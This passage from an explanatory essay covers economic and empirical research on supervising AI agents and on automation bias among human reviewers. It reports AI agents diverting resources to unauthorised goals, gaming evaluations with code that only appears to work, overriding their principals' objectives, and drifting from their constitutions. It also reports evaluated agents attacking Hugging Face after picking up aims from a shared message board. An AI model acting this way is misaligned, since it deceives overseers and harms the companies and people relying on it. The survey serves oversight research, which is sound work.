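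At the best choice, the last unit of capacity must be worth the same to the agent in either use. If Π is marginal profit, meaning the profit that one more unit of useful work would bring, this condition is

*m*Π = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*), or *b* = *ψ*/(*m*Π) − *b*₀.

Let each agent have 10 units of capacity, with *ψ* = 10 and *b*₀ = 1, and treat marginal profit as a fixed number for the moment:

| Situation | *m* | Π | Diversion *b* |
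|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| People expect to keep less of the profit | 0.8 | 2 | 5.25 |
| Useful work becomes more profitable | 1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Both changes together | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4 |

If *ψ* were 2 or less, the agent would divert nothing. So in this model, an agent can have a divergent goal and never act on it, because it would lose too much by doing so.

In the full model, marginal profit rises when agents across the economy divert more. Companies then have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until companies want to employ all of them. Labour is now cheaper and useful AI work is scarcer, so another unit of that work brings in more profit. This is why Π rises from 2 to 2.5, which lowers diversion from 4 to 3. Pinter calls this effect price discipline, and it works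 partly by cutting people's wages.

It also works only on an agent that cares about profit. Pinter gives the company's profit full weight in the agent's objective because, for example, revenue may pay for the agent's computing. An agent that cared only about the unauthorised task would divert all 10 units at any price.

### When shared risk weakens the discipline

Pinter assumes that diversion at one company can harm others, for instance by disrupting systems that they share. The more that all agents divert in total, *X*, the higher the probability *q* of a common loss:

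*q* = 1 − e^(−*ξX*) and *m* = 1 − *q*(1 − *ρ*).

*ξ* measures how dangerous diversion is, and *ρ* is the fraction of output that survives the loss. If there is a 25% chance of losing 80% of output, people can expect to keep 80% of profits, so *m* = 0.8. In the table, that raises diversion from 4 to 5.25, which makes the loss even more likely.

This feedback depends on the loss reducing profits but not the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. For example, an agent rewarded for passing a test today keeps that reward whatever happens to the company next year. If a disaster cut the reward by the same proportion as profit, the feedback would disappear, but diversion would still endanger everyone.

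Because expectations affect behaviour, the same economy can reach very different outcomes. In the simplified case, suppose the common loss is so unlikely that *m* = 1 as long as the average agent diverts less than 6 units, but above that level *m* drops to 0.5. If agents expect others to divert 4 units, each diverts 4, so the expectation is correct. If they expect 9, each calculates 10/(0.5 × 2) − 1 = 9, and the expectation is again correct. Price discipline might raise marginal profit from 2 to 2.5 in the second case. Agents would then divert 7 units, which is still above the threshold, so the bad outcome would persist.

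Pinter's example has outcomes in which agents divert about 3%, 35% and 87% of capacity. The middle one is unstable because a small error in what agents expect grows with each revision. The formula gives about a 14% chance of the common loss when agents divert 3% of capacity, and about a 99% chance when they divert 87%. The loss destroys 99% of output, so even the 3% outcome would be alarming in real life. Pinter chose the numbers to show that several outcomes are possible, not as estimates.

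Companies can together install too much AI capacity, because each one's purchases barely change the risk and so each treats the risk as fixed. In one of Pinter's examples, they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people. With two industries, companies can instead install too little, because expanding AI capacity in one industry may make the other's product scarcer and more valuable, which draws the second industry's agents back to useful work.

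All this assumes that many separate agents each ignore their effect on the whole economy. Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the agents of many companies, as one AI provider might. Such a controller would take into account that diversion endangers all its clients' income, which discourages diversion, but also that it lowers their wage bills, which makes diversion cheaper. Either effect can be larger.

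### What checking the agents achieves

Owners in the model can reduce *ψ* by paying for verification, such as hidden tests that deny an agent credit for code that only appears to work. If checking halves *ψ* from 10 to 5 in the simplified case, diversion falls from 4 to 1.5. But when every company checks more, useful AI work becomes plentiful, wages rise and marginal profit, Π, falls. If Π falls from 2 to 1.6, diversion rises to about 2.1, so checking still helps, but by less than a single owner would expect.

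As a result, more verification isn't always worth its cost. Pinter finds that owners would buy slightly too much of it if there were no common risk. With common risk, extra checking also protects other companies, and whether owners buy too much or too little depends on which effect is larger. But if all companies move a little money from AI capacity to verification, they can reduce diversion and the danger while keeping useful output roughly the same. The pump maker, for example, would buy somewhat less AI purchasing capacity and spend the difference on checking what it has.

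A human sign-off counts as verification in this sense only if it makes diversion less rewarding. In Pinter's model, the owner has formal authority throughout but can't reverse an allocation after the agent has made it. A manager who approves a finished order without knowing how the system used its computing time is in much the same position.

### Asking AI models how much AI systems will divert

No one has measured *ψ* or *ξ* for real companies. Pinter asked four AI models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software companies, and collected three answers from each. The models' central estimates imply a single outcome in which agents divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity and the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%.

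These figures are weak evidence. The AI models were asked directly how much agents would divert if there were no common risk, so the low diversion in the results mostly reflects their answers. The Google and xAI models put it at 4% to 6.5%, and the Anthropic and OpenAI models at 1% to about 2%. The economic model then added at most 0.13 percentage points. The twelve answers are also far from equivalent to those of twelve independent experts, since they came from four models that learned from much of the same text. Pinter set other important numbers, such as how fast the reward from diversion declines, without asking anyone. The less likely scenarios the models supplied also varied enormously, and two of the 36 implied a common loss with probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory, and it is best read as a way of making the economic model's assumptions explicit.

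### Which goals would spread?

Pinter's agents keep the same goals throughout. But if systems that gather more resources also produce more copies, goals could change across the whole population without anyone intending it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) studies machines that make both consumer goods and copies of themselves. An efficient machine makes one copy, to replace itself, and uses the rest of its electricity to make consumer goods. Occasionally, a copying error produces a machine that makes slightly more copies. People can't rewrite the software, but they decide which machines to buy and how much electricity to give them.

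If buyers understood each machine perfectly, they could refuse to pay anything for the copies of a machine that made too many copies. Its owner would then have little reason to run it, and an efficient economy could last. Ely and Szentes proved that the efficient economy can't last if buyers' measure of how many copies a machine made has any noise, however little. In that case, the only stable outcome is that machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

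Small deviations can spread because they are much harder to detect than large ones. Suppose the measured number of copies can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit. A normal machine, which makes one copy, then never shows a reading above 1.1. A machine that makes 1.05 copies shows one 12.5% of the time. If buyers scrap all its copies whenever that happens, it leaves 0.92 copies on average and dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies shows such a reading only 0.5% of the time, so it leaves about 1.005 copies on average and spreads.

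The theorem applies only if errors close to the limit are extremely rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would be detected 5% of the time, leave an average of 0.96 copies and die out. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the takeover would take. At half a percent growth per generation, such a machine's share would take about 2,800 generations to rise from one in a million to half of the total. That is less than eight years for software that copies itself daily, but about 14,000 years for factory robots that last five years each.

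Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asked whether AI agents could keep one another aligned in an economy where people make none of the decisions. In the model, some farms grow barley and others hops, and they must trade to make beer. Each farm's AI manager sends part of the beer to people and uses the rest to expand. A farm that gives away half its beer expands half as fast as one that gives away none, so generosity tends to die out.

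Farms can resist this by refusing to trade with selfish partners, but that rule tends to break down. While nearly every farm is generous, a farm that drops the rule loses nothing, and once enough farms have dropped it, selfish farms can trade freely. A stricter rule also rejects partners who don't enforce the rule themselves. It can withstand any single rare intruder but fails when changes keep happening in a small population. Suppose there are ten farms, the generous ones give away half their beer, and changes in either direction are rare and equally likely. Chassang's formula implies that the strict enforcers would be in control only about 0.2% of the time. They give away beer and refuse trades, so they shrink fast once they are in the minority.

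Chassang therefore proposed "pragmatic" enforcers, which share and exclude others fully only when enough of the population does the same. To test the four approaches, he ran simulations in which OpenAI's gpt-6-luna made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. Each farm followed a short written constitution that it could revise after every round.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Total sent to people | Trades completed |
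|---|---|---|---|
| Generous to people | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuses selfish partners | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuses partners who don't enforce | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Every constitution started with an instruction to return about half the beer, at least to partners that shared, but all of them drifted away from it, including the pragmatic one. The managers weakened their promises to people, added conditions, or replaced the promises with notes about which seeds grew best, though they rarely became openly selfish. To save money, Chassang replaced 40 farms per round and often rewrote principles at random, so the simulations can't show how fast real systems would change. Every farm could also read its partner's constitution before trading, which real companies could seldom do.

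Ely and Szentes rely on human buyers as the defence, but the buyers fail because they can't see small deviations. Chassang relies on other AI agents, which can see everything but are worse off for being generous. Both models assume that a system which gains resources can use them to multiply, and that its copies inherit whatever made it successful. Neither assumption is true of the pump maker's software today, because its developer decides what to train and sell, and the pump maker decides how many copies to run.

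In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich criticised a similar argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They replied that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that the argument isn't compelling as it stands. Thousands of years of breeding have made dogs tamer on the whole, but breeders can see whether a dog bites. Developers can select only for what they notice, so their selection could still favour software that takes slightly more than it should.

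### What AI agents do now

AI agents sometimes depart from what people ask of them. Pinter cites a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues that documented agents exploiting the evaluations in a controlled coding environment. *Of Models and Tin-Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023), cited in the comments on *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, tested something closer to the pump maker's problem. Agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. Those models are now several generations old, and results from set tasks don't carry over directly to ordinary work, where agents may have fewer chances or less reason to cheat.

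Cheating on a task is evidence for the first part of Christiano's account, in which systems pursue the measure instead of what people wanted, but it isn't evidence that a model has a goal of gaining resources. A model that fakes a result gets a better score in that run and keeps nothing afterwards. Even the false invoices in the business trials came from a model whose operator had told it to make as much money as possible. A system with a lasting aim would favour the same outcome in unrelated tasks, accept a worse score to get it, and try to carry money or computing power from one task to the next.

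An incident in July 2026 came somewhat closer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the investigations that Chassang cites, the agents had begun sharing discoveries on a message board, and some adopted aims and mistaken beliefs from earlier agents. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task but continued because others were doing it. Another saw the same messages and declined, calling the attack clearly unethical. In this case, an aim outlasted the agent that started with it because it spread through shared text. But the agents were still trying to complete their assigned exercises, and the reports don't suggest that they made full copies of themselves.

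An agent that never cheated in a test could still have a hidden aim. The influence-seeking system Christiano describes would behave well as long as good behaviour brought it more responsibility.

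## Why do people approve decisions they should reject?

A purchasing system that behaves well for a year gives the manager good reason to stop reading its orders closely, whether or not the system has a hidden aim. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a busy boss is often right to approve proposals she has not examined. So a manager who approves a bad order is not always careless. Estimating the value of checking an order helps distinguish a sensible shortcut from a failure.

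### When a check is worth its cost

Checking an order pays if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

A manager should check an order when *pdL* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that the order is bad, *d* is the probability that a check would reveal this, *L* is the loss a bad order causes, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes $5 of her time and reveals 80% of bad orders, and a bad order would lose the company $5,000. If 1% of orders are bad, a check prevents an average loss of $40, so she should do it. If 0.1% are bad, it prevents an average loss of only $4, so she should approve the order unread.

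| Share of orders that are bad | Value of a check | Best policy | Loss from bad orders, per order | Loss plus checking cost, per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $40 | Check | $10 | $15 |
| 0.13% | $5.20 | Check | $1.30 | $6.30 |
| 0.12% | $4.80 | Don't check | $6 | $6 |
| 0.1% | $4 | Don't check | $5 | $5 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the checks disappear but the average loss from bad orders halves, so a company can be safer after people stop reading the orders. In the middle rows, however, a tiny improvement in the software, from 0.13% to 0.12%, ends the checks and more than quadruples the loss from bad orders. The company is still 30 cents better off overall because it saves the manager's time, but anyone else harmed by the bad orders is worse off.

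In practice, a reviewer can also check a little more or a little less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who keeps checking until another minute would prevent less than a minute's worth of damage. In the simplest version, a worker who knows the AI system's error rate lets through about the same expected damage whether the system is good or bad, but spends less time checking a better one. In one example, a worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. By the same formula, a worker who overestimates it tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes.

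People seem to weigh the effort of checking an AI system against what is at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), cited in *Counting the Bandages*, found this in experiments with mazes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) concludes that when a missed defect feels remote, a shallow review is rational even for someone who intends to be careful.

### Very large losses and other people's losses

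An average loss of $5,000 can leave out a rare disaster. Suppose 0.1% of orders are bad, and one in every thousand of those bad orders costs $20 million because the housings burst and injure people. A check is then worth about $20 instead of $4, so the manager should read every order. Her own experience would lead her to the opposite conclusion, because if she handles 10,000 orders a year, she has only about a 1% chance each year of seeing such an order.

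If the company has only $1 million to lose, bankruptcy limits its share of the disaster's losses, and the injured people and the lenders bear the rest. A check is then worth $4.80 to the company's owners, slightly less than it costs. Smaller harms to outsiders can also lead a company to skip checks. If 1% of orders are bad and each bad order loses the usual $5,000, a company that bears a tenth of the loss gains $4 from a check that is worth $40 to everyone combined. It would skip the check, and the average loss per order would be $50 instead of $10. Pinter's model of shared risk contains a version of this problem.

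The formula also assumes that *p* is known, but checks are one of the main ways to learn it. If a software update raised the share of bad orders from 0.1% to 1% and nobody was reading them, skipping the checks would still look rational. That is a reason to keep reading some orders even when a single check isn't worth doing on its own.

### Misplaced trust

People often start out overestimating software. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes experiments in which most participants expected an automated aid to do far better than a human one. Explaining why the aid might err increased participants' trust in it, even though the experimenters had told them it made twice as many errors as they did.

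*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. One experiment found that people carry trust over from one AI system to the next, which they rarely do with human colleagues. A manager who had five good years with one purchasing system may therefore trust its replacement from the first day. In another experiment, with 9,000 participants, people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew least tended to avoid it and those who knew most came closest to relying on it the right amount.

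But trust only partly explains why people rely on AI. Radiologists in one of the experiments rated AI advice as worse than human advice but still relied on it. Among dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how far they relied on AI. Romeo and Conti still count trust as a main cause, along with the complexity of the task. They also list workload, time pressure, lack of expertise, the effort of checking, and the order in which people see information. People who saw an AI system's verdict on a defendant before forming their own were more likely to repeat its mistakes. The pump maker's manager always sees the AI's decision first, because every order reaches her as a finished draft.

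Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants followed advice when it matched what they already believed, whatever its source. The review's most common measure, agreement with wrong advice, overstates the problem if it includes people who would have made the same mistake without the advice. People also sometimes trust software less than they trust each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when the mistaken first opinion came from an AI system instead of a person.

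### Failing to look and failing to believe

Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when people follow the system without looking at easily available contrary evidence, and strong when they have seen that evidence and follow the system anyway. The manager's bias is weak if she approves a quote without opening last year's price list, and strong if she sees a 15% price rise and still approves.

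Jovchevski and colleagues treat weak automation bias as a form of negligence, because the manager could have known better and her job required her to look. With strong automation bias, she does look, but she gives the software's judgement more weight than her own simply because it comes from the software. Her failing is that she gives up the judgement she was there to exercise. Neither label fits if she has no real chance to examine the evidence. If the company sends her 960 orders a day, whoever set her workload is mostly to blame.

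Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. This answers a possible objection that strong automation bias is often good sense, because a manager who is unsure of herself has reason to defer to software that is usually right. They imagine a loan officer who doubts his own favourable view of an applicant with an irregular income, but who knows that the scoring system learned from data with too few such applicants. The system's good general record is then a poor reason to defer to it about this applicant.

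That is convincing when the reviewer knows of a specific weakness. When she doesn't, a single bad outcome can't show that she trusted the system too much, because well-placed trust sometimes leads to bad outcomes too. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI system in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality, but its help raised their overall accuracy score from 69% to 90%.

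Deferring is better judged by whether it helps or harms over many cases. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI help. In 67 cases, the experts replaced their own estimate with the system's. This improved 29 estimates and spoiled 38 that had been right, so the experts deferred somewhat too readily, although the experiment did not control for how confident they were. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provide clearer evidence from a game about trusting strangers. Among players who thought a stranger was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% took the risk without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI system encouraged them to. Advice labelled as from a human expert had no significant effect.

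### Fading attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that attention is central to why people miss a machine's mistakes. They found that people become complacent when their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A manager with a late delivery and a ringing phone deals with those first, because the purchasing system seems to be working fine without her. Distraction can't be the whole explanation, though, since later medical studies found automation bias in people who had only one task.

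Boredom can have the same effect as distraction. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about factories and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. This applies most directly to someone who supervises an AI system and can stop it, since a manager who approves orders one by one has something to do. But Bainbridge doubted that forced activity keeps people alert. Some plants made operators keep a log, and she observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", and clicking "approve" takes even less thought than that.

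### Rare errors

Experts also miss more errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal work over nine months. Only about 1% of all the images the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the cancers in the test images. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. They knew the later session was an experiment, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two conditions, but radiologists would presumably try at least as hard when they believed the patients were real.

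The usual explanation, given in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), is that people who rarely find a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. Demanding stronger evidence is often reasonable. Suppose a manager reviews orders, and an odd payment clause appears in 60% of bad ones and 5% of good ones. If half of all orders are bad, an order with the clause is 92% likely to be bad. If only 1% are bad, the likelihood falls to 11%, and she would usually be wrong to call the order bad. She should still stop it if a bad order costs $5,000 and a needless refusal costs $100, because approving it would lose about $540 on average and refusing it about $89. Her mistake would be to approve the order because it is probably good, without considering what each error costs.

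*The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection falls roughly with the logarithm of how often a target appears, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowers the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find this effect, perhaps because the task was easy. All of these experiments involved searching images, so the effect sizes may not carry over to purchase orders.

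If the effect does carry over, better software makes checks less valuable because there are fewer bad orders to catch and the manager catches a smaller share of them. When the share of bad orders falls from 1% to 0.1%, the manager's chance of recognising one might fall from 80% to 60%. A check would then be worth $3, instead of the $4 it would be worth if that chance had stayed at 80%.

### Lost skill

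Checking an order takes knowledge that people acquire by doing the work. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use, that people recall knowledge best when they use it often, and that they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. She added that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may ironically need the greatest investment in training.

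The pump maker would face the same problem if it stopped training buyers. In Romeo and Conti's review, professional experience protected people most against wrong advice, although experts also followed such advice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that the share of work people can check shrinks towards zero as AI work grows, while junior jobs disappear. The shrinking share does little harm if errors become rare enough, but the loss of skill as those jobs disappear is harder to dismiss because it weakens the checks that are still worth making.

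Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than a person, then asking a person to judge which of its decisions to accept is "an impossible task". That is too strong for purchasing. A manager can spot a gross error without negotiating better than the software, though she may be unable to tell whether it passed over a better supplier.

### Missing information

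Even a skilled reviewer can judge only the information she sees. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. For example, if a supplier's deliveries get later each month, a purchasing system might order earlier each month, which would keep the shelves full and hide the problem from the manager until the supplier collapses.

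Software is hard to judge from its output alone because many different faults can produce the same result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave feedback to an AI programming agent based only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task. The faults were in the code's logic, and the reviewers could not trace them from what they saw.

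A reviewer also needs to know where to look. *The Checking Problem* (2026) found that when a tool doesn't indicate how confident it is, the reviewer has no basis for checking only part of its output. If the manager has time to check only a tenth of the orders, she has to choose them by price, by habit or at random, and she may miss the bad ones.

### Time pressure

A check costs more when other work is waiting. If reading one order properly delays twenty others, and each delay costs the company $3, the check costs $65 instead of $5. Even if 1% of orders are bad, which makes a check worth $40, checking costs more than it saves. A manager who rushes is then responding sensibly to a queue that the company created.

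Time pressure also changes how people use AI advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 40 people, who moved closer to an AI suggestion when they had less time to decide after seeing it. More time to study the problem beforehand helped them trust their own judgement. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make the experts follow bad advice more often, but when they did follow it under pressure, their estimates were much further off.

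More accurate software relieves this pressure only if accuracy improves at least as fast as the workload grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the rate of mistakes, harmful approvals still rise by half.

### Incentives that punish delay

A manager may approve an order she should reject even if she doesn't trust the software too much, because a needless delay can hurt her more than a bad order. If she holds up an order, she may hear about it the same afternoon, when the production line stops. If she approves a bad supplier, the trouble may take a year to appear, and she can point out that the software recommended it. Suppose she thinks an order has a 20% chance of being bad. Refusing it costs the company $200 if it was good, and approving it costs $5,000 if it was bad. The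 company would want her to refuse, because it loses $160 on average if she refuses and $1,000 if she approves. But if a needless delay takes $500 off her bonus and a bad order takes off only $100, she loses $400 on average by refusing and $20 by approving, so she approves.

Jovchevski and colleagues give real examples of this and distinguish them from automation bias. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many preferred to use software that predicts reoffending because it reduced their own professional risk, although they did not consider it especially reliable. American doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, can be flagged as overprescribers and may lose their licences.

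Catching an error can also bring extra work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who has to redo the task after finding a mistake, and whose payoff is separate from the institution's. The worker can therefore be better off checking less than the institution needs.

Telling reviewers that they are responsible may not change this. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which 93 people selected job candidates. Warning participants that the AI system could err made them check more thoroughly, but stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Rewards can help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when the experimenters rewarded targets unequally, though a target's frequency still mattered more than the reward.

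Stronger incentives also become more expensive as software improves. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the accuracy of the AI system. This may be because penalties have to grow as bad orders become rarer. If a careful check takes $5 worth of the manager's effort, and the company can penalise her only when a bad order she approved comes to light, then by the checking formula the penalty has to exceed $625 when 1% of orders are bad and $6,250 when 0.1% are. Few people would accept the larger penalty without a much higher salary.

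## How often do human reviewers catch errors in experiments?

For decades, psychologists have planted errors to measure how often people catch them. Aviation Today (2000) credited Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick with the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. In their 1999 experiment, 80 students used a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges were always accurate.

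The aid did not report six events that the gauges plainly showed, and it gave wrong instructions during six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unreported events, while students with only the gauges missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, so they caught 35%.

The students with the aid still did better overall. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka gives their average score as 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for the students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed in about one event in five. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time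 when the true figure was 94%.

### Permission requests from AI agents

Anthropic used the same method in its August 2026 study, in which 1,053 paid testers refused a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Anthropic also tested an automated check, a model that reviews each action before it happens, and it blocked 89% of the commands.

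Adding a person after the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of them, or 5%. By contrast, the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop. Differences between testers could also explain it, because those who clicked through requests without reading them would have reached 50 sooner.

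Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result provides little information about individuals. Everyone may catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one person in seven may catch nearly all of them. Anthropic, which was about to make the check the default in its product, does not report how many safe commands the check blocked.

Anthropic found that 62% of real users had at some point switched the requests off or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. The experiment doesn't count commands that a reviewer never sees and so can't refuse.

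Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the severity of the harm in each session and judged whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

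These percentages can't show which method is safer, because users chose their own method and flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose each method was used for the same number of sessions and led to six seriously harmful ones. If the safety system flagged 95 sessions with manual approval and 250 with the automated check, the shares would still be 6.3% and 2.4%.

People did much better in an experiment that described each action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

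One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. People in a third group wrote four rules in advance, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". The table gives the share of people who refused when the assistant asked them about an action:

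| Action nobody had requested | Approved every action | Model referred some actions | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 12% | 16% | 0% |
| Read private messages | 65% | 57% | 26% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass | 68% | 61% | 39% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 79% | 70% | 52% |
| All seven actions | 60% | 54% | 33% |

People who decided on every action refused 60% of the overreaching ones and approved 94% of the necessary ones. Their real catch rate may have been higher, because many travellers would be glad of the airport call, so approving it was arguably not a mistake. Without that action, the group refused 68% of the overreaching actions.

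The model in the second group referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, along with three necessary ones, so every overreaching action that went ahead did so because a person approved it.

The written rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, 40%, because people set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later. Of the group's 245 overreaching actions, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 came back to the user as requests, of which people approved 133. If they had been as strict as the group that decided on every action, they would have approved about 80, and the two groups would have blocked nearly the same share overall.

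The rule-writers were less strict partly because cautious people had already chosen "never" for private information, so the assistant didn't ask them about it. That can't explain the lounge pass. Thirty-one of the 35 rule-writers received that request, and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had refused, 54% of the group would have approved the pass, compared with 32% of the people who decided on everything. Writing a rule may make people feel that they have already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment did not test this. People in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

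The participants had no money or messages of their own at stake. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the rule-writing group, but the result was similar without them. After a correction for testing several hypotheses, the difference between the rule-writing group and the group that decided on everything remained statistically significant, but the difference between the rule-writing group and the group with the model did not.

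### Checking code and school work

Finding a fault in finished work can take skill. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues watched 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent on six small tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic test in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the test but broke a stated requirement. The researchers had told all participants that the test covered only basic functions.

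Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They were not idle, as their progress through the checks shows:

| Step | Silent defects that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 of 71 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

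(Participants fixed the other two defects without such targeted checks.) The largest drop-off was between checking something and checking something relevant. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. Similarly, the pump maker's manager could carefully compare every order's total with the quote and never notice that the housings were the wrong grade of steel.

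The reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect in place. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), though some of that time must have gone into the repair itself.

After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in that round to 51% in the last three. They did extra checks equally often in both rounds, but recognised the defect more often in the second. Their confidence barely changed. Practice may have contributed as much to the improvement as the feedback did.

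Seeing the agent fail may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the real drop could be much smaller.

Teachers have also failed to correct errors that took no skill to find. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) sent 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10, along with a list of which of the five answers were right, and asked what mark it deserved. Some teachers saw four right answers, which made the fair mark 8 and the 5 too harsh, while others saw one, which made the fair mark 2 and the 5 too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI system.

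A teacher who left the mark unchanged would be 3 points from the fair mark. When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.4 points off on average if it came from a colleague and 1.6 points off if it came from AI. The average error was therefore 14% larger with AI, or 22% larger after Goulas and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the teachers' subject and region. When the mark was too lenient, teachers were 1.9 points off with a colleague's mark and 1.8 with an AI system's, a difference that could easily be chance.

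The presence of a wrong mark therefore mattered more than who gave it. On average, teachers removed about half of the error when the mark was too low and a little over a third when it was too high, although they could have removed all of it by counting the right answers. Some teachers wrote that marks should take account of illness or a pupil's home life, which might explain why they left some marks too high, but not why they left others too low.

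Goulas and colleagues attributed the AI effect mainly to teachers seeing a harsh AI grader as competent. That explanation is shaky, because teachers on average rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions. The exercise also differed from ordinary marking, because teachers judged one invented script in an online survey and nobody's grade depended on the answer.

### Mammography with AI support

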